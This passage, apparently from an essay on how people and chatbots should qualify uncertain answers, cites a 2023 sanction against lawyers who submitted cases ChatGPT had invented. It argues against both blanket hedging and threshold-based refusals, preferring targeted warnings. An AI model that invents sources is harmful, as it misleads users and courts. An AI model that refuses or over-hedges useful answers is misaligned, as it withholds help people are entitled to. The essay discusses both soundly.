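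Courts already expect people to recheck their claims when others question them. In 2023, a judge fined a lawyer, his colleague and their firm $5,000 after the lawyer relied on ChatGPT and submitted cases it had invented. The judge particularly objected that they had stood by the cases after others questioned whether the cases existed.

How much someone must check before passing on a chatbot's answer depends on what they claim. If they repeat the answer as their own view, they need enough support for it to satisfy at least Lackey's norm. If they report only that a chatbot gave the answer, they just need to be right about that, although a doctor who tells a patient this may still seem to endorse the answer.

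### Whether hedging makes answers useless

One objection to this caution is that users don't want a chatbot that qualifies every sentence. They would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and they would lose the quick, direct answers they found useful. Kalai and colleagues admit that stating probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

The objection is right about warnings that appear on every answer. If the drug chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to all 1,000 answers about interactions, the user should expect 88% of them to be right, the same as without the warning. If it instead adds the warning only to its answers to the 80 lay questions with an unchecked assumption, which are only 8% of the total, answers with the warning are right 65% of the time and those without it 90% of the time. The warning then helps the user decide which answers to check.

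Karnatak and colleagues want a system to explain what limits a particular answer and what the user should do about it, and to stand by that explanation when the user asks for confirmation or challenges the answer. They distinguish this kind of warning from low confidence, general disclaimers and occasional refusals to answer. A chatbot could say, for example, "The timing matters only if these two are safe together. Check that with a pharmacist before you take both." This is short, doesn't sound evasive, and is more useful than either a confident "at night" or an "I don't know".

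Refusing to answer can also deprive people of useful guesses. The mother who got her child's diagnosis from ChatGPT needed a possibility that a doctor could test. If a chatbot had assigned the correct diagnosis a probability of only 30%, a 75% threshold would have stopped it from giving that diagnosis. It could instead have named the condition, described it as far from certain and suggested a test to confirm it or rule it out.
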